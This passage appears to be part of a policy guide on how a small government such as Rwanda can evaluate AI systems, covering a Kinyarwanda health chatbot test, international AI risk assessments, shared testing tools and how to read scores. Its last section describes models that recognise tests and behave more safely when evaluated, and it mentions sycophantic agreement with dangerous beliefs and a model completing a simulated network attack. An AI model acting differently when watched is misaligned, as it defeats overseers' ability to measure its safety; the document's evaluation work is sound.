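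Orembo accepts that the frontier risks are legitimate concerns, and her point about weak institutions implies that they are more serious. The dispute is therefore largely about where scarce testers should work. Foreign institutes already test whether AI models can help people make biological weapons, but none is likely to examine Rwanda's welfare system. A small government can sensibly spend most of its own testing budget on deployed systems even if it believes a pandemic is the greater danger.

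### A chatbot for community health workers

Suppose Rwanda's health ministry wants to give community health workers a chatbot that answers medical questions in Kinyarwanda. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, Rwandan health workers responded positively to a similar tool that translated to and from Kinyarwanda, but people can like a tool that gives bad advice. The panel also reports that studies in Kenya found better outcomes with AI support in English, but Rwanda's chatbot would operate in a different language and health system.

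| Question | Evidence from abroad | What the ministry must check |
|---|---|---|
| Could the model help with weapons or cyberattacks? | Usable, if the tests covered the same version | Very little |
| Can users get round its safeguards? | A jailbreak found elsewhere probably works in Rwanda too | Whether Kinyarwanda opens new ways round them |
| Does it know medicine? | English scores show roughly what it knows | Whether that knowledge survives in Kinyarwanda |
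| Does its advice fit Rwandan treatment guidelines and available drugs? | Hardly any | All of it |
| Will workers use it sensibly, and can patients act on the advice? | Suggestions from Kenya and elsewhere | All of it |

The ministry can start by seeing what exists for its language. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, sort African languages into four groups according to how prepared they are for inclusion in safety benchmarks, from "fully ready" to "foundational support needed". It can then run a test of its own:

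1. The coordinator draws 400 questions at random from those that health workers really ask, removes anything that identifies a patient, and keeps the spelling and mixed languages.
2. A bilingual nurse writes an English version of each.
3. The engineer puts both versions to the exact product the ministry would buy, with its filters on.
4. Two clinicians independently mark every answer as safe and useful, safe but useless, or dangerous. A third settles disagreements.
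5. A bilingual nurse examines every question on which the English answer was good and the Kinyarwanda answer was not, to rule out a translation error.

For a score p on n questions, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If 360 of the 400 Kinyarwanda answers are safe and useful, the score is 90%, with a margin of error of about 3 points. The table shows what other sample sizes would achieve, assuming each clinician spends three minutes on each answer.

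| Questions | Margin around a score of 90% | Highest plausible rate of dangerous answers if testers see none | Clinicians' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.9 points | 3% | 20 hours |
| 400 | 2.9 points | 0.75% | 80 hours |
| 1,600 | 1.5 points | 0.19% | 320 hours |

The margin formula does not work when testers see no dangerous answers, so the third column uses a standard approximation, 3 divided by n. If testers see none in 400 questions, the result is still consistent with a true rate of 0.75%, or 750 dangerous answers a month if health workers ask 100,000 questions a month. The ministry should therefore set its pass mark before the test. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 2%, it can accept at most three dangerous answers in 400.

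Asking each question in both languages makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that, of 400 questions, the model answers 40 well only in English and 10 well only in Kinyarwanda. The gap is 30 questions, or 7.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3.4, so the ministry can be fairly sure that the language makes a difference. All these margins assume a random sample. If most of the questions come from two or three clinics, they will resemble one another and the real uncertainty will be greater.

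The clinicians' time is the main expense. UNDP's *Building Safer AI for All Languages* warns that using AI in some languages can cost up to five times as much as in English, but even at 10 cents an answer, the 800 answers would cost only $80.

Single questions cannot test how the chatbot handles a user who is confidently wrong. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) criticises existing multilingual benchmarks for treating safety as refusal, which misses cases where a model goes along with a dangerous belief. The nurses could script 50 longer conversations, such as one with a mother who has replaced her child's malaria treatment with a herbal remedy. Fifty conversations would give a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points, which is too wide to measure a rate well, but they would be enough to reveal a common fault.

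If the chatbot passes, the ministry can try it in a few health centres, with a nurse reading each answer before the health worker acts on it. Staff should record how often the nurse overrules the chatbot and whether patients it sends to hospital get there. Like the eye screening in India, the chatbot may help only where patients can get follow-up care. The trial should include at least one district where they often cannot, since a success in Kigali might not hold there.

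## International scientific assessments of AI risk

Scientific assessments are expert syntheses of existing research for policymakers, and they do not test models themselves. Rwanda's health ministry can put 400 questions to a chatbot, but it cannot read several thousand papers on AI and biological weapons, so it can use an assessment to learn what researchers know. Two international assessments cover AI. The International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report) grew out of the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, and the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) in 2025. Anyone can download their reports for free, so the reports are about as close to a pure public good as safety evidence can be.

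### How the experts produce the assessments

Britain commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair the Safety Report, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice. An interim version appeared in May 2024. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed in January 2025, and the second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), in February 2026. Bengio also co-chairs the UN Panel with the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa.

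| Step | Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Agreement at the Bletchley Park summit | General Assembly resolution 79/325 |
| Scope | Risks at the frontier of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts, except military ones |
| Authors | The chair and more than 30 writers | 40 members with three-year terms |
| Evidence | Research published before a cut-off date | Existing research, divided among seven working groups |
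| Government review | Government nominees comment, and the writers decide | No UN review or approval of the findings |
| Publication | Before each AI summit | Before the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance |
| Updates | Two full editions so far, with shorter "Key Updates" in between | An annual report, with thematic briefs in between |

Outside specialists read early drafts of the Safety Report. A combined draft then goes to the experts nominated by governments, a group of senior researchers, companies, and civil society groups. The writers adopt the comments they think appropriate. Reviewers of the second edition included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with Digital Umuganda, a Rwandan language-technology company.

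The UN's open call for Panel members drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Secretary-General proposed 40 names, with at most two of any nationality, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. Eight are from African countries, though none are from Rwanda or Kenya. Bengio described the Panel's working methods to the Assembly in June, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). Members ranked the seven working groups by how much they could contribute to each, and everyone could read every group's drafts. Volunteers from each group formed a smaller team to make urgent editorial decisions. The whole Panel met in person once, for three days in Madrid.

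The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July, less than four months after its first meeting, and left wider consultation with outside experts for later. The second Safety Report had over 100 contributors and two stages of review. Where the two reports differ on a technical point, the Safety Report probably deserves more weight, at least until the Panel publishes its first full annual report, due in May 2027 according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report* page.

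Agreement between the Panel and the Safety Report is weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent assessments would be. Bengio leads both, and at least two other Panel members were senior advisers to the second Safety Report. The Panel also cites the Safety Report when it warns that safety assurance depends on developers' goodwill and when it describes the evidence dilemma. An official who finds the same claim in both should check whether they rely on the same study.

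### One finding, from the original study to the summary

Most officials will read only a summary, which may be several steps away from the original research. One finding in both assessments comes from Kwa and colleagues at METR, the non-profit evaluator. They timed skilled people on software tasks and gave AI agents the same tasks. They then estimated each agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that the agent can complete with a given chance of success.

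| Where the finding appears | What a reader learns |
|---|---|
| Safety Report 2026, chapter on current capabilities | The best agents succeed half the time on tasks of just over two hours, and 80% of the time on tasks of 25 minutes |
| Safety Report 2026, chapter on future capabilities | Agents succeed about 80% of the time on well-specified software tasks of 30 minutes, and this length doubles every seven months |
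| Safety Report 2026, list of key developments | Agents can "reliably complete some tasks" that take a programmer about half an hour |
| UN Panel, executive summary | The length of certain software tasks that agents can accomplish doubles every four to seven months |

In the list of key developments, "reliably" means 80% of the time. If a job consists of five such tasks and the failures are independent, an agent with that success rate completes the whole job only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The word "some" refers to well-specified software tasks, so a ministry could not infer from these results how well an agent would process welfare claims.

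The UN Panel's summary leaves out the success rate altogether. It also widens the estimate of growth, which matters a great deal for any forecast. If agents can now do tasks of length L₀, and that length doubles every d months, then after t months they can do tasks of length

L = L₀ × 2^(t/d)

If the length of task that AI systems can complete starts at half an hour and doubles every seven months, it will reach about 58 hours after four years, or a week and a half of work. If it doubles every four months, it will reach 2,048 hours, or roughly a working year. A government planning its civil service around the first figure would need quite different plans for the second.

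The figures also went out of date quickly. The second Safety Report used evidence from before December 2025 and gave the longest time horizon at 50% success as just over two hours. In May 2026, METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, using a revised set of tasks. METR warned that these tasks could not reliably measure horizons longer than that.

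None of the summaries is false, but an evaluator who traces the finding to its source learns the success rate, the kind of task and the date, any of which could change a decision. Tracing findings takes little work for the small national team described earlier, because it requires no access to a model.

### What a government gets from them

The assessments give a ministry good reasons to be cautious about buying a Kinyarwanda chatbot. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday American culture but only 12% of questions about Ethiopian culture. After reviewing medical translation errors in Tigrinya, the UN Panel concluded that AI is not ready for high-stakes uses unless someone has adapted, constrained and tested it for the local language and culture. If a supplier presents English test scores, the ministry can cite this conclusion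 and ask for Kinyarwanda scores before signing a contract.

Both assessments also list what researchers do not know. The Panel, for instance, found that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop dangerous biological agents, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. Such lists help officials respond to salespeople or campaigners who claim to be certain.

The assessments contain hardly any new measurements. In a United Nations press release, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, described the realities in the Panel's report as "independently verified". This overstates the Panel's role, since its mandate is to synthesise existing research, and judging a published experiment is much easier than repeating it. The second Safety Report comes closer to producing its own evidence, with forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and scenarios from the Organisation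 for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), but these concern the future of AI in general.

A ministry cannot learn from either assessment whether the particular chatbot it wants to buy is safe. Both bodies also avoid prescribing policies, which makes it easier for governments with very different politics to take part. But it means that Rwandan officials, for example, must decide for themselves whether a 12% score on Ethiopian culture is a reason to worry about medical advice in Rwanda.

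The choice between the two assessments depends on the question. The first Safety Report had sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, but the second dropped them to concentrate on risks at the frontier. The UN Panel is therefore the better starting point for an official worried about an automated welfare system. It will not help an army considering AI for targeting, because the General Assembly limited the Panel to non-military matters.

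Governments have circulated the reports. The Australian Department of Industry's page *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) presents the second edition to Australian readers and names Liming Zhu as the country's representative on the report's advisory panel. The UN Panel's report informed the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the Dialogue as the first international AI forum to include all 193 UN member states. Neither example shows that a government bought, banned or delayed a system because of a report.

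### Which governments support them

A government supports the Safety Report by nominating an expert to advise the chair, which does not commit the government to the findings. Thirty countries, including the United States, China, Kenya and Rwanda, nominated experts for the first edition, as did the EU, the OECD and the UN. The second edition lists the same countries and organisations except the United States, which Bengio confirmed had declined to back it. Many of the writers and reviewers still worked at American universities and companies, so the report kept American expertise despite losing the US government's endorsement. That loss matters because most of the companies whose models the report discusses are American.

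The General Assembly adopted the resolution creating the UN Panel by consensus in August 2025. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, described the earlier disagreements in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The developing countries wanted governments to have a larger part in nominating experts and a loose link to the Panel through which they could guide its administration. Countries of the Global North fervently opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides readily agreed that the Panel needed protection from large technology companies.

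States could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a resolution that Oweke called vague. It did not explain how the Panel would get its rules of procedure. Developing countries nevertheless remained supportive. When the co-chairs briefed the General Assembly in June 2026, Uruguay thanked them on behalf of the Group of 77 and China, the developing countries' negotiating bloc.

The outcome disadvantages a government without its own testers, because that government cannot commission an answer to its own question. It can still ask the Panel for one. The co-chairs may brief the General Assembly up to twice a year, and the Panel has said it is ready to take on new tasks from member states. Rwanda, for example, could use a briefing to request a short report on medical chatbots in low-resource languages. If fifty other governments made the same request, the Panel would find it hard to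 refuse.

### The dispute over the UN Panel's independence

A week after the preliminary report appeared, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the Panel was asking for the public's trust without showing why it deserved it. They are researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, and Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, so they are unlikely to oppose having one.

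The Panel named its donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund financed by technology wealth. It did not publish the amounts, any conditions, or its members' declarations of interests. Tucker and colleagues said this is not evidence of capture, but they pointed out that the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate assessment body, keeps declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

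The Panel and the UN describe these safeguards:

- Members serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source.
- Members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict.
- The secretariat supports the Panel but does not direct its scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve the findings.
- Staff who help with drafting answer to the Panel on matters of substance.

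These rules deal reasonably well with governments that try to give orders, but they do less about the interests that members bring with them. Oweke counted four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies, and he doubted whether the Panel could shield its experts from the industry's influence. Members from industry may know things that the others need, but readers cannot tell what part they played in, say, a passage on companies' safety tests. Publishing the declarations would take the Panel little effort and would settle part of the argument.

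The secretariat is also contentious. According to Oweke, governments did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run it and preferred a wider group of UN agencies. That office now coordinates the secretariat and handles its fundraising, while other agencies supply most of the rapporteurs. Tucker and colleagues proposed a firewall between the secretariat and the scientific work, and a pooled fund that donors could not earmark for particular products.

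The critics also accused the Panel of relying on the kind of evidence it warns against. The Panel considers it a weakness that developers test their own systems, yet it supports many of its claims about capabilities with benchmark scores and forecasts from developers or organisations close to them. One of the critics' examples is METR's estimate of how quickly the length of tasks that agents can complete is doubling. The criticism is only partly fair here, because METR is not a developer, although it depends on developers for access to their models. The Panel could hardly have left out company data, since there is little other evidence on unreleased models. But it could have told readers which results came from a company's own tests, which from outsiders' tests done with the company's help, and which from tests that anyone can repeat.

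Another complaint is that the report hides disagreement. The Panel has a mandate to document both consensus and disputes, but it presented a "broad consensus" and added that no member need endorse every point. Ressa told the General Assembly that forty scientists who must agree will settle on a middle position, so governments were receiving "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". A minister would also want to know how many members wanted a stronger warning, and about what. Tucker and colleagues asked the Panel to set out competing views and to attach a level of confidence to each finding.

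Finally, they questioned why frontier AI and catastrophic risk were so prominent, and observed that this emphasis matches the research interests of some well-known members. Most of the seven working groups dealt with other subjects, such as the economy, human rights and child safety, so the Panel did not neglect them. But it has not explained how it ranked its topics, so nobody can rule out that the ranking simply reflects the Panel's membership.

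In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) objects to the Panel's assumptions. He argues that although the Panel warns that a few companies control AI, it also promotes the rapid spread of AI in poorer countries and encourages them to attract private investment. In his view, a country that follows this path may gain capacity by building domestically owned data centres, but also become more dependent on Nvidia chips, American cloud services and OpenAI's models. He has the same worry about the proposed Global Fund on AI if technology companies supply much of what it distributes. McNeil also rejects the Panel's description of its mandate as "strictly scientific, non-political", because deciding what counts as an opportunity is already a political choice.

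McNeil is right that evidence cannot settle whether a country should want more AI. He is less fair when he faults the Panel for not recommending a redistribution of control over computing power and data, because the Panel's mandate forbids it to prescribe policy. The Panel also presented open-weight models as a way to reduce dependence on suppliers. A small government can reasonably rely on the Panel for evidence about what AI systems do and how they fail, and decide for itself how much AI it wants.

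The British government holds the copyright to the Safety Report, and its AI Security Institute provides the secretariat together with Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded. The AI Security Institute tests models itself, so it helps produce a report on how well such testing works. Bengio and his colleagues had full discretion over the content, and Bengio thanked Britain for agreeing to this. Still, the report relies on Britain for so much of its support that it would be vulnerable if the British government lost interest.

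### Where the climate comparison fails

When the first Safety Report came out, the UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit* described it as inspired by the IPCC. Both synthesise other people's research, but governments have a much larger role in the IPCC. They help to define the questions, review the drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line, while the experts remain responsible for judging the evidence. Having approved the summary, governments find it hard to dismiss later.

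Oweke described the need for such bodies to strike a balance, because too much government interference damages the credibility of the science, but governments may ignore results they had no part in producing. The IPCC accepts some political pressure in exchange for commitment from governments. The two AI assessments have made the opposite choice, and the American withdrawal from the Safety Report shows how easily a government can abandon a document it never had to approve.

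The IPCC's procedure would be far too slow for assessing AI risk. One of its cycles takes six or seven years, and a quantity that doubles every seven months grows about 4,000-fold in seven years.

Even a yearly report can quickly become outdated. Work on the first Safety Report ended on 5 December 2024. Before it came out in January, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, that were far better than any before. Bengio had to add a note at the front because the results included a breakthrough in abstract reasoning that he had thought out of reach until recently. The second edition reported that most experts agreed AI could not solve mathematical problems that required novel insight. Seven months later, GPT-6 Astra was proving open problems from the Erdős collection.

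The UN Panel hopes to fill the gaps between its annual reports with thematic briefs. It has named AI and the environment, child safety, and the effectiveness of governance instruments as possible subjects, but none seemed to have appeared by mid-August 2026. Briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than the annual report, so a government should treat one as an early warning and look for the underlying studies before it makes an expensive decision.

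Researchers who study AI risk face secrecy on a scale that climate scientists rarely do. A researcher in Nairobi can check a claim about warming by downloading the same temperature records as a colleague in Geneva, but she cannot examine an unreleased AI model or read the reports of what went wrong during its training. The people who write AI assessments are mostly in the same position, even if some of them work for developers, because they can cite only public information.

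AI assessments also differ from the IPCC's in who holds the data. Governments run many of the weather stations and satellites on which climate science depends, so the states that approve an IPCC summary also supply much of the data behind it. In AI, companies hold the data, and neither assessment has the power to demand it. The UN Panel published its report, which has a section on the dangers of AI agents, less than two weeks after the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal. The report could not have mentioned the incident because OpenAI did not disclose it until September.

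## Shared test software, benchmarks and incident records

A scientific assessment cannot show Rwanda's health ministry how the chatbot it wants to buy behaves, but the ministry does not have to write every test itself. Governments, companies and non-profits have published software for testing AI models, along with many thousands of questions to use with it. Much of this is free.

### Running a test that someone else wrote

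Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) released its testing software, Inspect, as open source in spring 2024. An Inspect test has three main parts: a dataset of questions with target answers, a solver that puts each question to the model, and a scorer that marks the reply. An engineer can therefore swap in another model or set of questions without rewriting the rest. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, contains more than 200 ready-made tests of coding, reasoning, knowledge and other abilities.

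Suppose the ministry wants to know whether a model answers medical questions well enough to be worth testing further in Kinyarwanda. The steps below largely follow *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the first best-practice document from the International Network (NAAIMES).

1. The evaluators write down which decision the result will inform. They then choose a medical benchmark and read some of its questions, and reject it if the leading models all score close to 100%.
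2. The engineer downloads the questions and the software and records the version of each.
3. The engineer connects the model, which for a commercial product usually means entering a key that identifies the ministry's account. The record should include the model version, the company hosting it, the settings and whether its safeguards are on.
4. The team tries a few questions and compares the results with published scores.
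5. It runs the full test, with more than one attempt at each question.
6. A program marks the multiple-choice answers. For open answers, a second AI model usually acts as judge.
7. Clinicians mark a random sample of the open answers without seeing the judge's marks, and an evaluator reads the transcripts of failures.
8. The team reports the score with its range of uncertainty and keeps the full logs.

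The choice of host in step 3 can change the result. Two hosts may offer the same model but allow different lengths of text or store its parameters at different precision. The ministry should therefore test through the host it would buy from.

Repeated attempts are necessary because a model can answer the same question differently each time, even with the setting for randomness at zero. However, they are a poor substitute for more questions. With n questions and k attempts at each, the margin of error for the average score is roughly

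1.96 × √(B/n + W/(n × k))

where B is the variance in the model's success rate from one question to another, and W is the average variance between attempts at the same question. Suppose the average score is 80% and B and W are both 0.08. One attempt at each of 100 questions gives a margin of 7.8 points. Five attempts at each reduce it only to 6.1, whereas one attempt at each of 500 questions reduces it to 3.5 for the same number of queries. Repetition is more useful for finding out whether the model is consistent, which matters to a nurse who will ask only once.

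The clinicians' check is easy to skip when an AI judge seems reliable. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that statistical tests on uncorrected judge scores produce too many false findings, and that for many numerical measures of agreement the risk is highest when judge and humans agree almost perfectly. A judge can agree with clinicians about most answers and still slightly favour one model's style, and with enough answers that small bias looks like a real difference between models.

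Arawjo recommends a correction called prediction-powered inference, which in its simplest form is

corrected score = judge's average on all answers + average of (human mark − judge's mark) on the checked answers

If the judge passes 90% of 1,000 answers, but passes 88 of a random 100 that clinicians also mark and the clinicians pass only 80, the judge's 8-point excess is subtracted to give a corrected score of 82%. The clinicians mark only a tenth of the answers, and the ministry doesn't have to assume the judge is accurate.

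### Inspect, Moonshot and AILuminate

AISI's Engineering Playbook, published on 18 June 2026, describes the five layers of infrastructure around Inspect. A team of five can ignore much of this infrastructure.

| Layer | What it covers | Does a small team need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate | Designing and running repeatable tests | Yes |
| Isolate | Safe places to run untrusted code | Yes, if it tests agents |
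| Connect | Managing queries to developers, with records and cost control | A simple version |
| Run | Researchers' machines, data and computing | A rented machine may be enough |
| Scale | Hosting the largest open-weight models | Rarely |

METR has built its own testing platform on Inspect, and Apollo Research switched to Inspect from its in-house software after a three-month trial. More than 240 people have contributed code to Inspect. A small government benefits from this because other users will find many of the faults before it does. If Britain stopped maintaining Inspect, Rwanda could keep its copy, but somebody would have to update it whenever AI developers changed how outside software connects to their models.

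Singapore's AI Verify Foundation maintains Project Moonshot, which combines benchmarks with red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). AI Verify Foundation (2024) listed ready-made tests from two large academic collections, HELM and BIG-bench, and the option to add local questions. According to its documentation, users can connect popular commercial models with a key, but must write a short "connector" for an application on their own server. The ministry could use such a connector to test the whole chatbot, including its filters and instructions, because the chatbot may behave quite differently from the model underneath. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) is also adding the tests it recommends for AI applications to Moonshot.

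AILuminate is mainly a standard safety test, whereas Inspect and Moonshot are general toolkits. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers, developed it to cover 12 categories of hazard. The test is available in English, French and Chinese, with about 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones in each language. A group of specialised AI models marks the answers. A system's grade depends on how many unsafe answers it gives compared with reference models, which are good open models with at most 15 billion parameters. A good grade therefore shows that a system did well relative to those models, but its error rate may still be too high for a clinic.

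With 12,000 prompts there is little sampling error, so mistakes by the marking system matter more. If 1% of a chatbot's answers are unsafe, and the marking system flags 90% of those but also 1% of the safe ones, the measured rate will be about 1.9%, and more than half of the flagged answers will be safe.

A team can run AILuminate's demonstration version offline for free. It has a 10% sample of the prompts and uses Llama Guard to grade responses, according to MLCommons' *Technical Users*. Llama Guard is one of the filters that mostly missed harm when Azime and colleagues tested them in African languages. If the ministry translated the demonstration prompts into Kinyarwanda and still graded responses with Llama Guard, it could easily give a dangerous chatbot a reassuring score. AILuminate's first versions also used only single questions, so they left out harms that depend on longer exchanges,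 according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*.

### What the International Network agreed and left open

The Network's ten members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Their July 2026 document is voluntary guidance for outside evaluators. It builds on a draft that NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the American institute, had released for comment.

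The Network also wants evaluators to define exactly what they are measuring and explain why the test measures it. Evaluators should score every model by the same rules, but they may use different prompts to find the best each model can do. This search for good prompts, called capability elicitation, can mislead testers who keep adjusting a prompt until it happens to suit the test questions.

The Network's remedy is to divide the questions into separate sets. Testers explore with two to five questions, adjust their prompts on 70–80% and use the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. This makes the result fairer but less precise. If a team has 400 questions and keeps 100 for the final run, the margin around a score of 90% doubles from about 3 points to 6. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb because the number of questions in each set matters more. A ministry testing a finished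 chatbot with fixed settings has little to adjust, so it could use nearly all its questions for the final score.

*Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (July 2026), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, omits much of what a small government needs. It covers only automated tests that already exist and excludes agents, red-teaming, the design of new tests and the interpretation of results, among other things. The Network had agreed in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February, that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures, but the Australian document gives no method for doing so.

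The Network also left several questions open:

- Which steps should evaluators with little money do first?
- Is a cheaper version of a test good practice?
- How can testers measure a model's awareness of a test if the model does not mention it?
- Does every evaluation need a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm?
- How should evaluators test a whole AI system, and how flexible should their report templates be?

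The first two matter most to small teams. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the French institute has suggested starting with the decision and asking which results would change the next step. Testers would then run a light test and go deeper only if it showed something. This would save the Rwandan team a lot of work. If the ministry would insist on a Kinyarwanda trial whatever the English score, it can use a published English score and spend its money on the trial. The Network plans to work on agents next.

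### How to read a published score

In April 2026 the British institute, AISI, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and would take human experts an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

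A reader might conclude that the model succeeds 30% of the time, but ten attempts cannot establish that. The usual margin of error fails with so few. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, showed that it generally makes small tests look more certain than they are, and shrinks to zero if a model passes or fails every time. They recommend alternatives that include the Wilson interval. For a success rate p in n attempts, it runs between

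[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.3 and n = 10, this is

(0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384

so the range is about 11% to 60%. If the model had failed all ten times, the range would have been 0% to 28%, and a government could not have concluded that the attack was beyond it.

The range matters less to a defender than to someone ranking models. At 11%, the bottom of the range, an attacker making 20 independent attempts would still have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. A government with a similar network should therefore prepare for the attack, whichever figure in the range is right.

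Comparing two scores requires more care. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quoted the institute's result for a newer version a month later, 6 successes in 10 attempts. The range for that result, 31% to 83%, overlaps heavily with the range for the first, so the rise from three successes to six could easily be luck. But the newer version also solved a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. The two results together are better evidence of improvement than either alone.

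The Canadian institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the innovation ministry ISED, compares a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly with one that answers 87. The uncertainty range for the first is 74% to 89%, which includes the second's score, so the second may not be better. Checking whether two models' ranges overlap is only a rough test, because they can overlap slightly even when the difference is real. If both models answered the same questions, testers should compare them question by question, which removes much of the noise.

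The Wilson interval also covers only the luck involved in ten attempts at this one simulation, not the differences between the simulation and a real network. The British institute pointed out that The Last Ones had no active defenders and that the model paid no penalty for setting off alarms, which made the attack easier than many real ones. But performance was still improving when each attempt reached its limit of 100 million tokens, or word fragments, so an attacker using more tokens might do better. No formula can correct the 30% for both problems.

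Failures need the same attention. The April version failed at Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment, after getting stuck in the ordinary office systems. The institute therefore warned that the result did not show the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. An official who saw only a score of zero in a table would probably have concluded that it was.

### Why testers keep some questions secret

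Publishing a test's questions lets everyone check the test, but the questions become less useful once developers train models on them, a problem called contamination. Some testers put a unique piece of text, called a "canary string", in their files so that developers can exclude the files from training data or others can detect their use. But developers can ignore the string, and people copy questions without it. Developers can also use published questions to generate thousands of similar ones for training, so a test may become less useful even if no model has memorised it word for word.

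Some test questions are dangerous to publish. Testing whether a model can help make a chemical weapon may require a detailed question and its correct answer, which together form part of the instructions. A list of successful jailbreaks would also help criminals. ISED suggests publishing how testers made and checked such a dataset, with harmless invented examples, and sharing the real contents only with vetted recipients. These would include members of the International Network, so Kenya, which is a member, is better placed to get access than Rwanda, which is not.

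Testers have three main ways to protect a test, and each costs something to governments outside the group that holds it.

| Remedy | What it protects against | Cost to an outside government |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back some questions | Memorised answers | It cannot inspect or translate the questions that count |
| Write new tasks regularly | Memorised answers | It needs new local versions and cannot easily compare scores over time |
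| Let a trusted custodian run the test | Memorised answers and dangerous content | It depends on the custodian's choice of models, languages and dates |

Testers can also use held-back questions to detect contamination. Suppose they divide 800 questions at random and publish half. If a model later gets 95% of the public questions right but only 85% of the private ones, with a margin of error of about 4 points on the difference, the developer has probably trained on the public half. AILuminate has both public and private prompts, so MLCommons could make the same comparison if the two sets are equally difficult. But the Canadian institute thinks testers must hold back a large proportion of the questions to reduce the risk substantially, which leaves outsiders with fewer to use.

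Private test questions may not stay private, because anyone who tests a commercial model over the internet sends the questions to the company that hosts it. Testers should check how long the host keeps queries and whether it may train on them, and should use their most sensitive questions only under an agreement that covers both points.

Replacing a benchmark's tasks reduces the chance that models have already seen the answers in training, but it takes continual work. LiveBench, a general benchmark, frequently replaces its tasks and has about 55 questions for each, according to Bowyer and colleagues. At a score of 80%, the margin of error on each task is roughly 11 points. A program can easily change the numbers in an arithmetic problem, but a person has to write and check a new medical question in Kinyarwanda. A new set of questions may also be harder than the old one. A team can test for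 this by keeping a copy of an open-weight model from before either set existed and running it on both. If the model scores five points lower on the new set, that set is probably harder.

A custodian can offer the strongest protection, but outsiders have to trust much that they cannot check. Rwanda could reasonably ask how many questions the test contains, which languages they are in, how the custodian chose them, which model version was tested, how uncertain the results are and what money the custodian receives from developers. It still could not tell whether a question about medicine was wrong. The custodian could address this by letting two visiting experts read a sample of the questions under supervision.

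The ministry has its own 400 questions from health workers, which other governments could use. If it publishes them, every country with Kinyarwanda speakers can use them, but only once or twice before they lose much of their value. It could instead keep them private, reuse them for years and run them for neighbours on request. Publishing 100 and holding back 300 would probably be a good compromise, since outsiders could see what the test looks like and the ministry would keep enough questions for a reasonably precise score.

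### Models that recognise a test

A model may recognise a test from the style of its questions alone, so keeping a test secret does not prevent evaluation awareness. Some models mention the test in their written reasoning, and the International Network asks testers to report this alongside the score. A model that does not mention the test may still have recognised it, and researchers have no settled way to measure this.

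A model can appear much safer than it is if it recognises test questions. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 10% of real conversations, but recognises half the questions in a test and always answers those safely. The test will show a rate of 5%. Repeating the test will not correct this error, because the model will recognise the same questions again.

Shared tests are probably especially vulnerable, since people discuss them online and developers run them often. Any flaw in a shared test also affects every government that uses it. If five governments use the same 200 questions and get the same reassuring score, they may mistake one piece of evidence for five. They could learn more from a smaller, separate test made from real messages, with their spelling mistakes and mixed languages.

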